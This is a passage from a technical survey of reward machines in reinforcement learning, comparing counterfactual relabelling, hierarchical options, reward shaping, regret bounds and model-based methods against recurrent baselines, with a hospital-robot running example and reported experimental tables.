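Suppose a recurrent policy has recorded the same contaminated entry, with hidden state h at the door. A designer could replace h with a hidden state h̄ from an episode in which the robot was clean, and the network could compute the next hidden state because its update rule applies to any vector. But the environment returned a reward of 0 because this robot was contaminated, and neither h̄ nor the update rule specifies the reward a clean robot would have received. The designer could train a second network to predict that reward, but the learner would then be training on estimates. To get the correct reward, the designer needs a rule that maps histories to rewards, such as a reward machine.

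A learner can also go through an automaton's states one by one. The robot's automaton has only two non-terminal states, whereas a hidden state of 256 numbers has too many possible values to list, most of which no history would produce. The meaning of a particular vector also shifts as training changes the weights.

Even without swapping, a recurrent learner needs more data for each training example than CRM does. The standard method in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* uses a context of 160 steps, while a CRM example needs only six items: s, ū, a, r̄, s′ and ū′.

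Relabelling is also possible without an automaton. Hindsight experience replay (2017) relabels a step as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal state, which works because the rule for whether a goal has been reached is known. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that reward machines can express objectives that this method cannot, such as reaching a goal while avoiding certain objects, or repeating a circuit. However, policies trained with hindsight replay can generalise to goals that were not in training, and it is unclear how to make CRM policies generalise to unfamiliar machines in the same way.

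### One value function per automaton state

CRM grew out of an algorithm from 2018, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate function q̃ᵤ(s, a) for each machine state u. After a step with events σ, it moves every q̃ᵤ(s, a) toward

δᵣ(u, σ) + γ max over a′ of q̃ᵤ′(s′, a′), where u′ = δᵤ(u, σ).

With tables, QRM and CRM behave identically, because CRM's single table q(s, u, a) is QRM's separate tables placed side by side. They differ with neural networks, where QRM trains one network per machine state and CRM trains a single network that receives u as an extra input.

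QRM and CRM performed comparably in water world, a simulated box of moving coloured balls. But CRM needed a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to match QRM, whereas each of QRM's networks had six hidden layers of 64. CRM's network had about two million weights between its hidden layers, compared with about 20,000 in each QRM network. CRM is easier to program because the designer only has to add the relabelled examples to the replay buffer.

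### Options for moving between automaton states

A reward machine also divides a task into parts. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) uses this division to train a set of options. An option is a policy together with the states in which it may start and a condition for stopping. HRM creates one option for each pair of connected machine states, and the option ends when the machine changes state or the episode ends. A higher-level policy selects the next option based on (s, u).

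The hospital robot's machine has six such pairs: contaminated to clean, clean to contaminated, clean to delivered, contaminated to violated, and self-loops on contaminated and clean. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out self-loops and options that lead to bad terminal states, so the robot would keep only the first three. When an agent must bring both coffee and mail to an office, the higher-level policy can learn to send it to whichever is nearer first.

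Each option receives the machine's ordinary reward, plus a bonus r⁺ when the machine reaches the option's target state and an adjustment r⁻ when it moves to some other state. In the grid experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0. Every real step trains all the options through counterfactual experience.

HRM can converge to a suboptimal policy, even with tables, because it rewards an option for reaching its target quickly and not for where it leaves the agent. Suppose the hospital has two decontamination stations. One is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the ward, and the other is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the ward. The option for becoming clean learns to go to the nearer station, because its discounted bonus is 0.9² = 0.81 there and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 at the other. The robot then delivers after 15 steps for a return of 0.23, although using the other station would let it deliver after 9 steps for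 a return of 0.43. The higher-level policy cannot correct this, even with more training, because it has only one option for becoming clean.

### Shaping rewards computed from the machine

The hospital robot earns nothing until it delivers, which makes early learning slow. Potential-based shaping adds extra reward computed from a potential Φ assigned to each state. The extra reward for a step is

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

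Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for the terms from the first and last states. If terminal states have a potential of 0, the extra rewards sum to −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy. They therefore don't change the ranking of policies, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

Someone still has to choose Φ, and the machine supplies a way to compute it. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can make any events happen at will. The value of a machine state is then

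v\*(u) = max over σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v\*(δᵤ(u, σ))].

Value iteration solves this by starting every v at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. In the robot's machine, the clean state has value 1, because the event w earns a reward of 1 immediately. The contaminated state has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the robot must first become clean. The two terminal states keep a value of 0.

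The published method sets Φ(s, u) = −v\*(u), so the potentials are −0.9 for contaminated, −1 for clean and 0 for the terminal states. The table gives the resulting rewards with γ = 0.9. Its last two columns give the target of the first update when all q-values start at 0 or at 2.

| Step | Machine reward | Shaping reward | First target, start at 0 | First target, start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
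| stay contaminated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.89 |
| become clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| enter contaminated (violated) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| stay clean | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| become contaminated again | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.99 |
| deliver | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Some of these numbers seem counterintuitive, since becoming clean earns less than staying contaminated and breaking the safety rule earns 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that violations earn a reward. Every terminal state must have the same potential, so shaping cannot treat delivered and violated differently. With this choice of Φ, any move to a terminal state earns a positive shaping reward.

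The optimal policies are nevertheless unchanged, because every policy gains the same 0.9. A robot that stays contaminated for ever collects 0.09 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which is what a robot that commits a violation collects at once. A robot that becomes clean immediately and then waits for ever also collects 0.9. In the corridor of five cells described earlier, the robot that delivers in six steps collects 0.9 + 0.59 = 1.49, so delivering is still best.

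Early in training, however, the learner does not yet know these totals. If its q-values start at 0, a contaminated robot at the ward door finds that entering is worth 0.9 and stepping back about 0.09, so it tends to enter again until it learns that other actions lead to more. If the q-values start at 2, entering has the lowest first target a contaminated robot can encounter, so the robot quickly turns to other actions. The guarantee about optimal policies does not limit how many violations the robot commits while it learns.

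Wiewiora (2011) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* why the starting values matter so much. He proves that a Q-learner with shaping makes exactly the same updates as a learner without shaping that has Φ added to its starting q-values. If the learners choose actions by comparing q-values within a state, as most do, they also behave identically. For the hospital robot, shaping with a start of 2 is equivalent to starting without shaping at 1.1 for contaminated and 1.0 for clean. Shaping with a start of 0 is equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1. Wiewiora notes that starting below the true values can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

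Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the effect on a 25 by 25 grid. They used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best guidance. With initial q-values of −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial q-values of 0, it converged fast but took much longer to settle, and raising them to 0.01 solved that problem.

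Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, chosen to offset the starting q-values. This fixes the incentives for ordinary steps but can worsen those for terminal steps, and the agent may then explore mainly ways to end the episode. They also note that the potential must be 0 when a time limit cuts an episode short, or the shaping can change which policy is optimal.

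Reversing the sign of the published potential would give the hospital robot −0.9 for a violation, 0 for becoming clean, and −0.09 for staying contaminated. These values look more sensible for a learner whose value estimates start at 0. But by Wiewiora's result, a learner whose estimates start at 2 would behave as if they had started at 2.9 or 3, and would take longer to correct these optimistic estimates.

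### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated domains. Every learner, including the baseline, received the automaton state, so the results measure the benefit of using the machine during training, not the advantage of explicit memory over learned memory.

In office world, a small grid, the agent fetches coffee or mail, or patrols four locations, while avoiding the decorations. In each of 60 independent trials, it learned four such tasks in rotation. CRM quickly reached optimal performance on all four and did far better than the baseline. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on suboptimal policies. When the agent learned only the hardest task, CRM still did best, but its lead over the baseline was smaller. In the rotation, a single step could improve the policies for all four tasks.

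The second domain is a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, such as collecting iron and wood in either order and then using a factory to make a bridge. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 6 trials on each of 10 random maps. The ranking was similar, but the gap was much larger. They describe Q-learning alone as hopeless here because rewards are so rare.

In Water world, the agent steers a white ball and must touch coloured balls in a given order. In some tasks, touching a wrong colour ends the attempt. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a table no longer works, and the learners used Double DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate q-values from stored steps. CRM reached the best policies over 10 maps with 2 trials each, both when it learned ten tasks together and when it learned one strict sequence alone.

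The fourth domain, HalfCheetah, is a simulated running robot with six joints. The learners used DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. In the first task, the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps and earned a reward of 1,000 per lap, minus a small penalty for large forces. Over 20 runs, CRM averaged about 9 laps by the end of training and HRM about 6. HRM completed fewer laps because it was short-sighted. Its robot reached each turning point at full speed and overshot, while the CRM robot slowed down beforehand. DDPG without relabelling did no better than random movement even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

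A second HalfCheetah task was designed to favour HRM. The robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and earned a reward of 1,000 only there. Counterfactual experience adds little here, because no step taken elsewhere earns the 1,000 in any automaton state. HRM gave its options a bonus at every marker and reached the fifth in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably.

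Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the two grids, made HRM worse in office world, and did not help in the continuous domains. In water world with ten tasks, it lowered the performance of every method. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests a partial explanation. The grid learners started with all q-values at 2, far above any return they could earn, and negative potentials brought those values closer to the actual returns. Neural networks usually start with outputs near 0, so the same potentials would make their initial estimates pessimistic. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the equivalence is proved only for tabular learners.

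### Limits of counterfactual experience

CRM updates the clean robot's values with an action that the contaminated robot chose. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning, DQN and DDPG allow this because they can learn about one policy from the actions of another. The basic policy-gradient method does not, because it assumes that the policy it is training chose the actions, and the clean robot might rarely choose what the contaminated one did.

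Computation also grows with the size of the machine, because after every step CRM performs one update per automaton state and HRM performs one per option. The table gives the average running times that Toro Icarte and colleagues measured without shaping.

| Domain | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office world, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
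| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |

Relabeling adds little overhead when a graphics processor can handle the extra examples in parallel, as in water world with one task, but the overhead is large when the learner relabels each step for every state of ten machines. If a designer combines ten two-state requirements into one machine with 1,024 states, the learner generates 1,024 examples from each real step.

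The problem is worse for machines with clocks. *About Time* (2025) studies timed reward machines, in which rewards can also depend on how long the agent takes. Each counterfactual example needs a clock value and a delay as well as a machine state, so the number of combinations can be very large. *About Time* limits the number by using only clock values close to the real one, typically within 5 units, and only delays that allow the machine to make a transition.

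A more serious limit is that CRM can record false experiences when the automaton state influences how the environment responds. The convergence theorem assumes it has no such influence. Suppose the ward door has a sensor that opens it only for a clean robot. When a contaminated robot pushes against the closed door, CRM would record that a clean robot pushed and the door stayed shut, although the door would have opened for one. The robot could then learn that going to the ward is useless.

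The same bias can appear when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In the cookie study, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that enters the green room and sees a cookie. This cannot happen when the machine state is "no cookie", so training that state's policy on the step would bias it. They therefore reuse a step for a machine state only if the recorded data contain the same events in that state after the same preceding events.

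The remedy is partial because it checks whether an observation is possible, but not how likely it is. The agent finds a cookie in the green room half the time when the machine state is "cookie in either room", and every time when the state is "cookie in the green room". Steps from the second state pass the check for the first, which makes the green room seem more likely to have a cookie than it is. In the experiments, learning with counterfactual experience was faster but less stable than learning without it.

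*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments in which the automaton governs the dynamics and not the reward. In its gene therapy game, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, after which they tend to improve. Because the dynamics differ before and after this change, Corazza and colleagues reuse a step only for automaton states on the same side of it. If the automaton is correct, this restriction preserves the convergence guarantee.

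The restriction also reduces the benefit of counterfactual experience. The gene therapy automaton has four states before the change and one after it. An agent that knew the automaton soon learned to trigger the change, and from then on each step updated only one state. Over the first 100,000 steps, each step updated 2.3 states on average, and counterfactual experience raised the average return by 3.4 points out of a possible 100. In a second game, about traffic lights, the change was harmful and rarely happened early in training. Each step updated 5.7 states on average, and the gain was 16.2 points. Both gains are averages over 50 training runs.

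## How much training data does an explicit automaton save?

At each step, the hospital robot's labelling function outputs one of four labels: d, c, w or no event. Over 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ possible label sequences, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Entering the ward ends the episode, so a robot still working after 20 steps has produced one of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) sequences without w. The robot's machine maps each of these to one of two non-terminal states, contaminated or clean.

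These counts overstate the saving, because no practical learner treats every history separately. A recurrent network can also map many histories to similar hidden states and learn about them together. An explicit automaton saves data in two more modest ways. The policy receives the automaton state from the start of training, so it does not have to learn what to remember. The learner can also share experience between automaton states, because the building is the same whether the robot is clean or contaminated. Most theorems and experiments measure only the saving from sharing, since they compare learners that all receive the automaton state.

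### Regret bounds

Regret is the total reward that an optimal policy would earn on average over T steps, minus the total that the learner earns. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) bounds the regret of a learner that sees both the environment state and the automaton state. The algorithm estimates transition probabilities from counts and considers every model that fits the counts reasonably well. It then follows the policy that earns the most in the most favourable of these models. This makes unfamiliar actions look promising, so the learner tries them.

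A general-purpose algorithm of this kind can run on the product process, but it counts transitions from (door, clean) and (door, contaminated) separately. Leaving out logarithms, its regret bound is of order

D√(|U| |S| |A| K T),

where |U|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of automaton states, environment states and actions, and K is the largest number of states that can follow one action. The diameter D is the expected number of steps between the two pairs (s, u) that are hardest to connect. When the machine is deterministic, Bourel and colleagues pool the counts across automaton states, and |U| disappears from under the root.

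The average loss per step is the regret divided by T, so its bound shrinks in proportion to √(|U|/T). Keeping that bound at a fixed level therefore takes |U| times as many steps without pooling as with it. This factor is 2 for the hospital robot and 1,024 for ten combined two-state requirements. Because it compares upper bounds, the real saving may be smaller.

The saving can also be larger if the machine moves only between neighbouring states. Bourel and colleagues describe a machine whose states form a ring, where one event moves it a step clockwise and another a step anticlockwise. Crossing the ring takes a long time, so D is large, but each event leads only to a neighbour, so a wrong estimate sets the learner back by about as much as a short trip. The regret bound then falls by a factor of |U|^1.5. For a ring of ten states, that is about 32 times less regret and 1,000 times fewer steps.

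*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) studies episodes of H steps with a known machine, and allows events to have random effects on the machine, as when a robot has to wait because a parcel is not ready. With |S| environment states, |A| actions and T steps in total, the leading term of the regret bound is √(H|S||A|T), and the number of automaton states enters only through a logarithm. This term dominates the others once T reaches H³|S|³|A|², if |S||A| is at least H. For a building with 400 positions, four actions and episodes of 100 steps, this threshold is about 10¹⁵ steps, far more than any robot will take.

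According to Lin and Zhang, a general-purpose learner on the product process cannot have a better guarantee than √(H|U||S||A|T). Bourel and colleagues point out that the standard lower bound relies on specially constructed hard environments, none of which is the product of an environment and a reward machine. Such a learner may therefore need less data on reward machine tasks than the bound suggests.

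### When the automaton is unknown

A problem is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some algorithm has a high probability of finding a near-optimal policy from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bourel and colleagues state that processes are not PAC learnable when both rewards and transitions can depend arbitrarily on history.

Learning becomes possible again if a finite automaton governs the dependence on history, even if the learner sees neither the automaton's table nor its current state. Researchers call such a problem a regular decision process. Ronca and De Giacomo published the first online algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for these problems in 2021, but Bourel and colleagues describe its bound as prohibitively large. Cipollone and colleagues achieved near-optimal data requirements for learning from a fixed set of recorded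 data in 2024.

Lin and Zhang prove a more encouraging result for environments in which only the reward depends on history. Their learner first explores without any reward, until it has accurate transition estimates for the places a policy is likely to visit. Someone then supplies the reward function, and a planner computes a policy. The main term in the number of exploration episodes is of order

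|S|⁵|A|³H²G²/ε²,

where G is the most that any trajectory can earn and ε is the loss the designer tolerates. The number of possible histories does not appear, and the same data serve for any reward function. A history-dependent reward therefore does not make exploration hopeless if someone can state the rule behind it. A recurrent learner has to infer that rule from the rewards it happens to receive.

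The theorem covers only how much data is needed, not how much computation. It assumes a planner that can handle any history-dependent reward, which may be very hard to build. With a small automaton, planning is ordinary value iteration on the product process.

### Sharing one model of the environment

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) presents QR-Max, an algorithm that uses this kind of sharing. QR-Max extends R-Max, an older method that counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold, R-Max plans as if that action led to the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try it.

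QR-Max counts environment transitions and automaton transitions separately. It estimates p(s′ | s, a) from every visit to (s, a), whatever the automaton state. It also records which automaton state follows u when the agent arrives at s′. Because the automaton is deterministic, one observation of each pair (u, s′) is enough. Trapasso and colleagues used a threshold of 39 visits for the environment.

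Suppose the hospital building has 400 positions, with four actions available at each. R-Max on the product process needs 400 × 2 × 4 × 39 = 124,800 observations to learn the full model. QR-Max needs 400 × 4 × 39 = 62,400 for the environment and 400 × 2 = 800 for the automaton. With 1,024 automaton states instead of two, R-Max needs about 63.9 million observations and QR-Max needs 472,000. Trapasso and colleagues prove that the number of steps on which QR-Max acts noticeably worse than optimally grows with the QR-Max total, apart from factors for the discount rate and the required accuracy.

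QR-Max observes the automaton's current state but must learn its transitions. A variant, QR-MaxRM, is given the whole automaton and adds counterfactual updates. Trapasso and colleagues tested both on three grid tasks. In the first, the agent fetches a letter and then a coffee and delivers both. The second is an office with walls and ornaments that carry a 100-point penalty when touched. The third has a nearby coffee machine worth 1 point and a better one worth 1,000. Training stopped when a statistical test on 10,000 evaluation episodes no longer detected a difference between the agent's returns and those of an optimal policy. The table gives the average number of training steps over ten runs.

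| Task | QR-MaxRM | QR-Max | R-Max | QRM | Best UCBVI variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and coffee, 10 × 10 | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 | 142,015 |
| Office with ornaments, 12 × 9 | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 | 250,800 |
| Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 80,160 |

UCBVI is another general-purpose method that learns a model and favours unfamiliar actions. Trapasso and colleagues used the optimal solution to work out a favourable episode length for it. PSRL and OPSRL, which sample plausible models at random, took 88,437 and 128,188 steps on the first task and ran out of memory or computing time on the second.

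Comparing R-Max with QR-Max shows that sharing the environment model cut the steps by factors of 3.4, 11.2 and 4.1. Knowing the automaton and using counterfactual updates cut them by further factors of 3.5, 7.8 and 3.6. QRM, the older algorithm that trains one value function per automaton state, also uses counterfactual experience, but it learns no model and explores less systematically. On the third task, it spent millions of steps fetching the cheap coffee, because relabelling steps gives no information about the better coffee machine unless the agent visits it.

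None of these baselines was recurrent, and all of them received the automaton state. In a test with continuous positions, a version of QR-Max came close to optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a DQN that also received the automaton state needed more than 500.

### Splitting the automaton into sub-tasks

*T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shares experience differently. It translates a temporal logic formula into an automaton and groups the automaton's transitions by the fact that triggers them. In one task, an agent must touch four coloured balls in one order and four others in another order. The automaton has 26 states and 106 transitions, but these involve only eight colours. Touching the red ball is the same skill wherever it occurs in the automaton, so one learner can handle it. The method needs at most 16 learners for this task, counting the true and false versions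 of each fact separately.

The learners train in parallel, each with its own copy of the environment. A table with a value for each pair of automaton state and sub-task determines which sub-task comes next. When a learner completes its sub-task, it uses the next learner's network to estimate the value of the resulting state. This counters the short-sightedness of HRM, whose options do not account for the state in which they leave the agent.

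Miao and colleagues compared the method with six others over ten runs per task. The table lists environment interactions in millions, followed by the success rate. The Mod method trains one learner per automaton state.

| Task | Automaton states | T4NMTD | Mod | QRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls, two orders of three | 17 | 0.8, 100% | 0.8, 100% | 1.3, 100% | 2.0, 0% |
| Coloured balls, two orders of four | 26 | 1.5, 100% | 1.9, 100% | 3.0, 0% | 3.0, 0% |
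| Running robot, one order | 5 | 1.3, 100% | 1.4, 100% | 4.0, 0% | 4.0, 0% |
| Running robot, either of two orders | 9 | 1.5, 100% | 2.0, 100% | 4.0, 0% | 4.0, 0% |
| Race car, one order | 5 | 1.1, 100% | 3.0, 0% | 2.5, 16% | 2.3, 40% |
| Race car, either of two orders | 18 | 2.5, 100% | 4.0, 0% | 4.0, 0% | 4.0, 0% |
| Frozen lake, one passenger | 6 | 4.4, 100% | 20.0, 0% | 20.0, 0% | 19.1, 10% |
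| Frozen lake, two passengers | 11 | 4.9, 100% | 20.0, 0% | 20.0, 0% | 20.0, 0% |

T4NMTD was the only method to succeed on the last four tasks in every run. It needed the fewest interactions, or tied for the fewest, on all eight tasks. It learned more slowly when transitions were grouped at random or when learners couldn't use each other's value estimates. On a new task in the same environment, reusing the trained sub-task networks made it converge more than 2.67 times as fast as starting over.

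Part of this saving depends on simulation. T4NMTD stores intermediate states and starts its learners from them, so the learner for the final sub-task does not need to complete the earlier ones first. This means returning to the middle of a task thousands of times, which nobody can do with a real hospital robot making deliveries.

Miao and colleagues attribute the poor results of QRM and HRM to inaccurate counterfactual experiences. This explanation is doubtful because counterfactual steps are exact when the automaton does not affect how the environment changes, and their own task definition meets that condition. Another possible cause is the reward shaping they added to every baseline for fairness. In the earlier water world experiments, shaping had worsened the results of the closely related CRM. The six baselines again included no recurrent policy.

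### A learned automaton against LSTMs

The cookie study by Toro Icarte and colleagues (2021, extending a 2019 paper) compared automata with recurrent networks. Its agents received a labelling function but no automaton, so they also had to learn the automaton from data.

Toro Icarte and colleagues considered choosing the machine whose best policy earns the most reward, but this would require training a policy for every candidate. Instead, they use the counts of possible next events described earlier. If N(uₜ, σₜ) is the set of event combinations that followed machine state uₜ and events σₜ in the recorded data, the search minimises

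Σₜ log |N(uₜ, σₜ)|.

Suppose the agent is about to enter a room from the hallway. A one-state machine has to allow five outcomes: the button room, or the green or blue room, each with or without a cookie. The penalty for each such step is log 5, or 1.61. A machine in the state "cookie in the green room" allows only three outcomes, because the green room must contain a cookie and the blue room cannot. This reduces the penalty to log 3, or 1.10.

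With unlimited data from a policy that tries every action, any perfect machine within the allowed number of states minimises this sum, but a machine can also minimise it without being perfect. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a hidden force that usually pushes the agent down until the agent presses a button. Pressing the button changes the probability of moving up, but moving up is possible either way, so recording the press does not lower the sum.

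The search starts from a random machine, evaluates every machine that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best of them. When no change helps, it restarts from another random machine. To save time, it first merges repeated labels, which shortens a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this local search against tabu search, which avoids recently visited machines, and two commercial solvers. The local search found or tied for the best solution in 85 of 120 test problems. The better of the two solvers did so in 60, mostly problems with little data. With a million steps of data, the local search took less than two and a half minutes on 62 processor cores.

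The agent learns its first machine from 200,000 random steps, then trains a policy on the observation and the machine state. If it encounters an event combination that the machine had ruled out, it adds the episode to the data and searches for a better machine. If it finds one, it replaces the old machine and retrains the policy from scratch.

All three test domains have three rooms joined by a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in, and 5 percent of its movements fail. In the cookie domain, each episode lasts 5,000 steps. In the symbol domain, a symbol and sometimes an arrow in one room indicate which symbol to visit in the others. In the 2-keys domain, the agent has to open two doors with different keys and can carry only one key at a time.

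The recurrent baselines were A3C, ACER and PPO, which are policy-gradient methods, each with an LSTM. A fourth baseline was double DQN with the last ten observations as input. All four received the output of the labelling function, so they did not have to learn to detect events. Toro Icarte and colleagues also favoured the baselines in their graphs by plotting, at each point in training, the best of 30 runs for each LSTM method and the best of five for the windowed DQN, but the median of 30 runs for the automaton agents.

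The automaton agents still performed much better than the baselines. They reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain, while the baselines did better than random play but made little progress in any domain. Because the baselines never reached the same performance, the comparison gives no ratio of the training steps each approach needs.

Comparing two automaton agents roughly separates the savings due to the machine state from those due to counterfactual experience. The first agent used double DQN with the machine state as an extra input and no counterfactual experience. It outperformed the LSTMs, so the state alone was enough for most of the advantage. The second added counterfactual experience, which sped up learning and, in the 2-keys domain, led to considerably better policies. The instability mentioned earlier appeared with machines from tabu search,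 probably because errors in the machine also corrupt the relabelled examples.

### Were the recurrent baselines strong enough?

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argue that such comparisons often underestimate recurrent agents. Earlier papers had found these agents worse than specialised methods for partially observable problems. Ni and colleagues carefully chose a recurrent agent's architecture and settings, then tested it in 21 environments taken from work on six such methods. In 18 of them, it needed less data and reached higher final performance than the specialised methods. Their abstract lists problems such as adapting to new tasks and assigning credit over time, but does not mention reward machines. The result therefore does not directly contradict the cookie study, but it is a good reason to examine how that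 study treated its LSTMs.

The tuning was limited. Each LSTM run drew its size from four options and its learning rate from a hundredfold range. ACER and PPO runs also varied one further setting, and everything else kept its default value. Thirty runs allow only seven or eight per LSTM size. Most runs may have had poor settings, so showing the best run helps less than it seems to.

The automaton agents also trained on 32 stored steps from a replay buffer after every real step. A3C and PPO discard their data soon after using it, so some of the gap could come from replay. It cannot explain the whole gap, because ACER also uses replay and the windowed DQN had the same buffer, network layout and settings as the automaton agents. The window is a weak form of memory, however. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that an optimal route between rooms takes fewer than ten steps, so the window could in principle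 hold what the agent needs. But an untrained agent may wander in the hallway for much longer, and its window then contains nothing useful.

Network size is a less likely cause. The automaton agents used five layers of 64 units, whereas the LSTMs had up to 512 units.

The choice of domains probably mattered more. In all three, the agent has to remember a few discrete facts, and the labelling function outputs exactly the events that reveal them. A machine with at most ten states could therefore store most or all of the information the agent needed. The baselines received the same event signals but were not built on the assumption that a small automaton could summarise them. That assumption is a real advantage of the design when it is correct, but the three domains do not show how the agents compare when it is wrong.

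The study is good evidence that a small automaton can save a great deal of data on tasks of this kind compared with the LSTM agents of 2016 and 2017. It does not show how much data an automaton would save compared with a recurrent agent that had the same replay and event signals and was tuned as carefully as Ni and colleagues' agent. The QR-Max and T4NMTD experiments do not answer that question either.

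## Do long tasks fail for lack of memory or of credit assignment?

In the cookie study, the LSTM agents made little progress even though they received every event signal. Their returns do not show whether the networks lost the relevant information or kept it but never learned to connect a button press to the cookie eaten much later. A correct automaton removes the memory problem, but not necessarily the credit assignment problem.

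### Two lengths

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, measure each problem as a number of steps. Their first measure, memory length, comes in four versions. The reward memory length is the smallest n for which the last n observations, with the actions between them, predict the expected reward as well as the full history does:

E[rₜ | last n observations, aₜ] = E[rₜ | full history, aₜ] for every step, history and action.

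The transition memory length is the same quantity for the next observation. A policy's own memory length is the number of recent observations that its actions depend on, and its value memory length is the number needed to compute its expected return. For an optimal policy with the shortest possible memory, they prove that

policy memory ≤ value memory ≤ max(reward memory, transition memory).

The proof first bounds the value memory. A policy's value is a sum of future rewards, so computing it takes enough history to predict the rewards, the observations and the policy's later actions. The first of those later actions is one step ahead, so the history it depends on reaches one step less far into the past. The value memory is therefore at most the largest of the reward memory, the transition memory and the policy memory minus one. The proof then shows that the policy memory is at most the value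 memory. If the value needed less history than the policy used, an agent could pick the action with the highest value from the shorter history and do at least as well, so the original policy would not have had the shortest memory. Together, the two bounds imply that the policy memory is at most the larger of the reward and transition memories, since it cannot be at most itself minus one.

Credit assignment length counts future steps. Let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected discounted reward over the next n steps if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy. An action is greedy if it has the highest expected return over the rest of the episode. The credit assignment length at h is the smallest n for which some greedy action has a higher Gₙ than every non-greedy action. A policy's length is the largest value among the histories it encounters, and a task's length is the smallest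 among its optimal policies.

### The robot's two lengths

Suppose the hospital robot needs 10 steps to reach the decontamination station and 30 more to enter the ward, with nothing on the way that could contaminate it. On this route, when the robot stands at the ward door, its observation at the station is the 30th most recent. But the robot might wander for hundreds of steps between the two, so the reward memory length is the whole episode.

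A policy can sometimes need much less memory than this bound. In one card game that Ni and colleagues analyse, episodes last up to 831 steps and the agent earns a reward whenever it repeats the first card. The reward memory length is the whole episode, but an optimal policy needs only two steps of memory because it can copy its own previous action. In a straight corridor, the robot could similarly keep moving in the direction it last moved and turn around only at the station, but this rule would fail after a single random move in the wrong direction.

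If the policy receives the automaton state, the memory length falls to 1 because the product process is Markovian, but the credit assignment length remains 40. A robot that sets off for the station at once and one that first waits a step both earn 0 for the first 39 steps. On the 40th step, the first robot earns its reward while the second is still at the door.

### Passive and Active T-Mazes

Ni and colleagues built two versions of the T-Maze, a long corridor that ends in a junction with two possible goals. A cue called the oracle shows which goal is correct. An episode lasts T steps, just long enough for the agent to walk the corridor and turn. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal and receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule. An agent without memory can only guess which goal is correct, so its average return is 0.5.

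In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the oracle, and its final turn depends on that first observation, so the memory length is T. The credit assignment length is only 1 because every mistake immediately lowers the reward. The Active T-Maze places the oracle one step to the left of the start. The step left to the oracle earns nothing until the agent picks the correct goal at the end, so both lengths are T.

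The agents used double DQN with either an LSTM or a small GPT-2 transformer, and their context covered the whole episode. Ni and colleagues also tested two pixel-based tasks. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples, then must choose the matching colour out of three. In Key-to-Door, it earns a reward at the door only if it picked up a key before the apples. The table summarises results over ten runs per length.

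| Task | Lengths tested | Credit assignment length | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 50–1,500 | 1 | falls below 0.5 from length 250 | solves every length up to 1,500 |
| Active T-Maze | 20–500 | full episode | fails at 250 | better than the LSTM around 100, fails at 250 |
| Passive Visual Match | 60–1,000 | at most 18 | near chance above 120 | slightly better, but still near chance |
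| Key-to-Door | 60–500 | full episode | low success at 250 | better around 100, low success at 250 |

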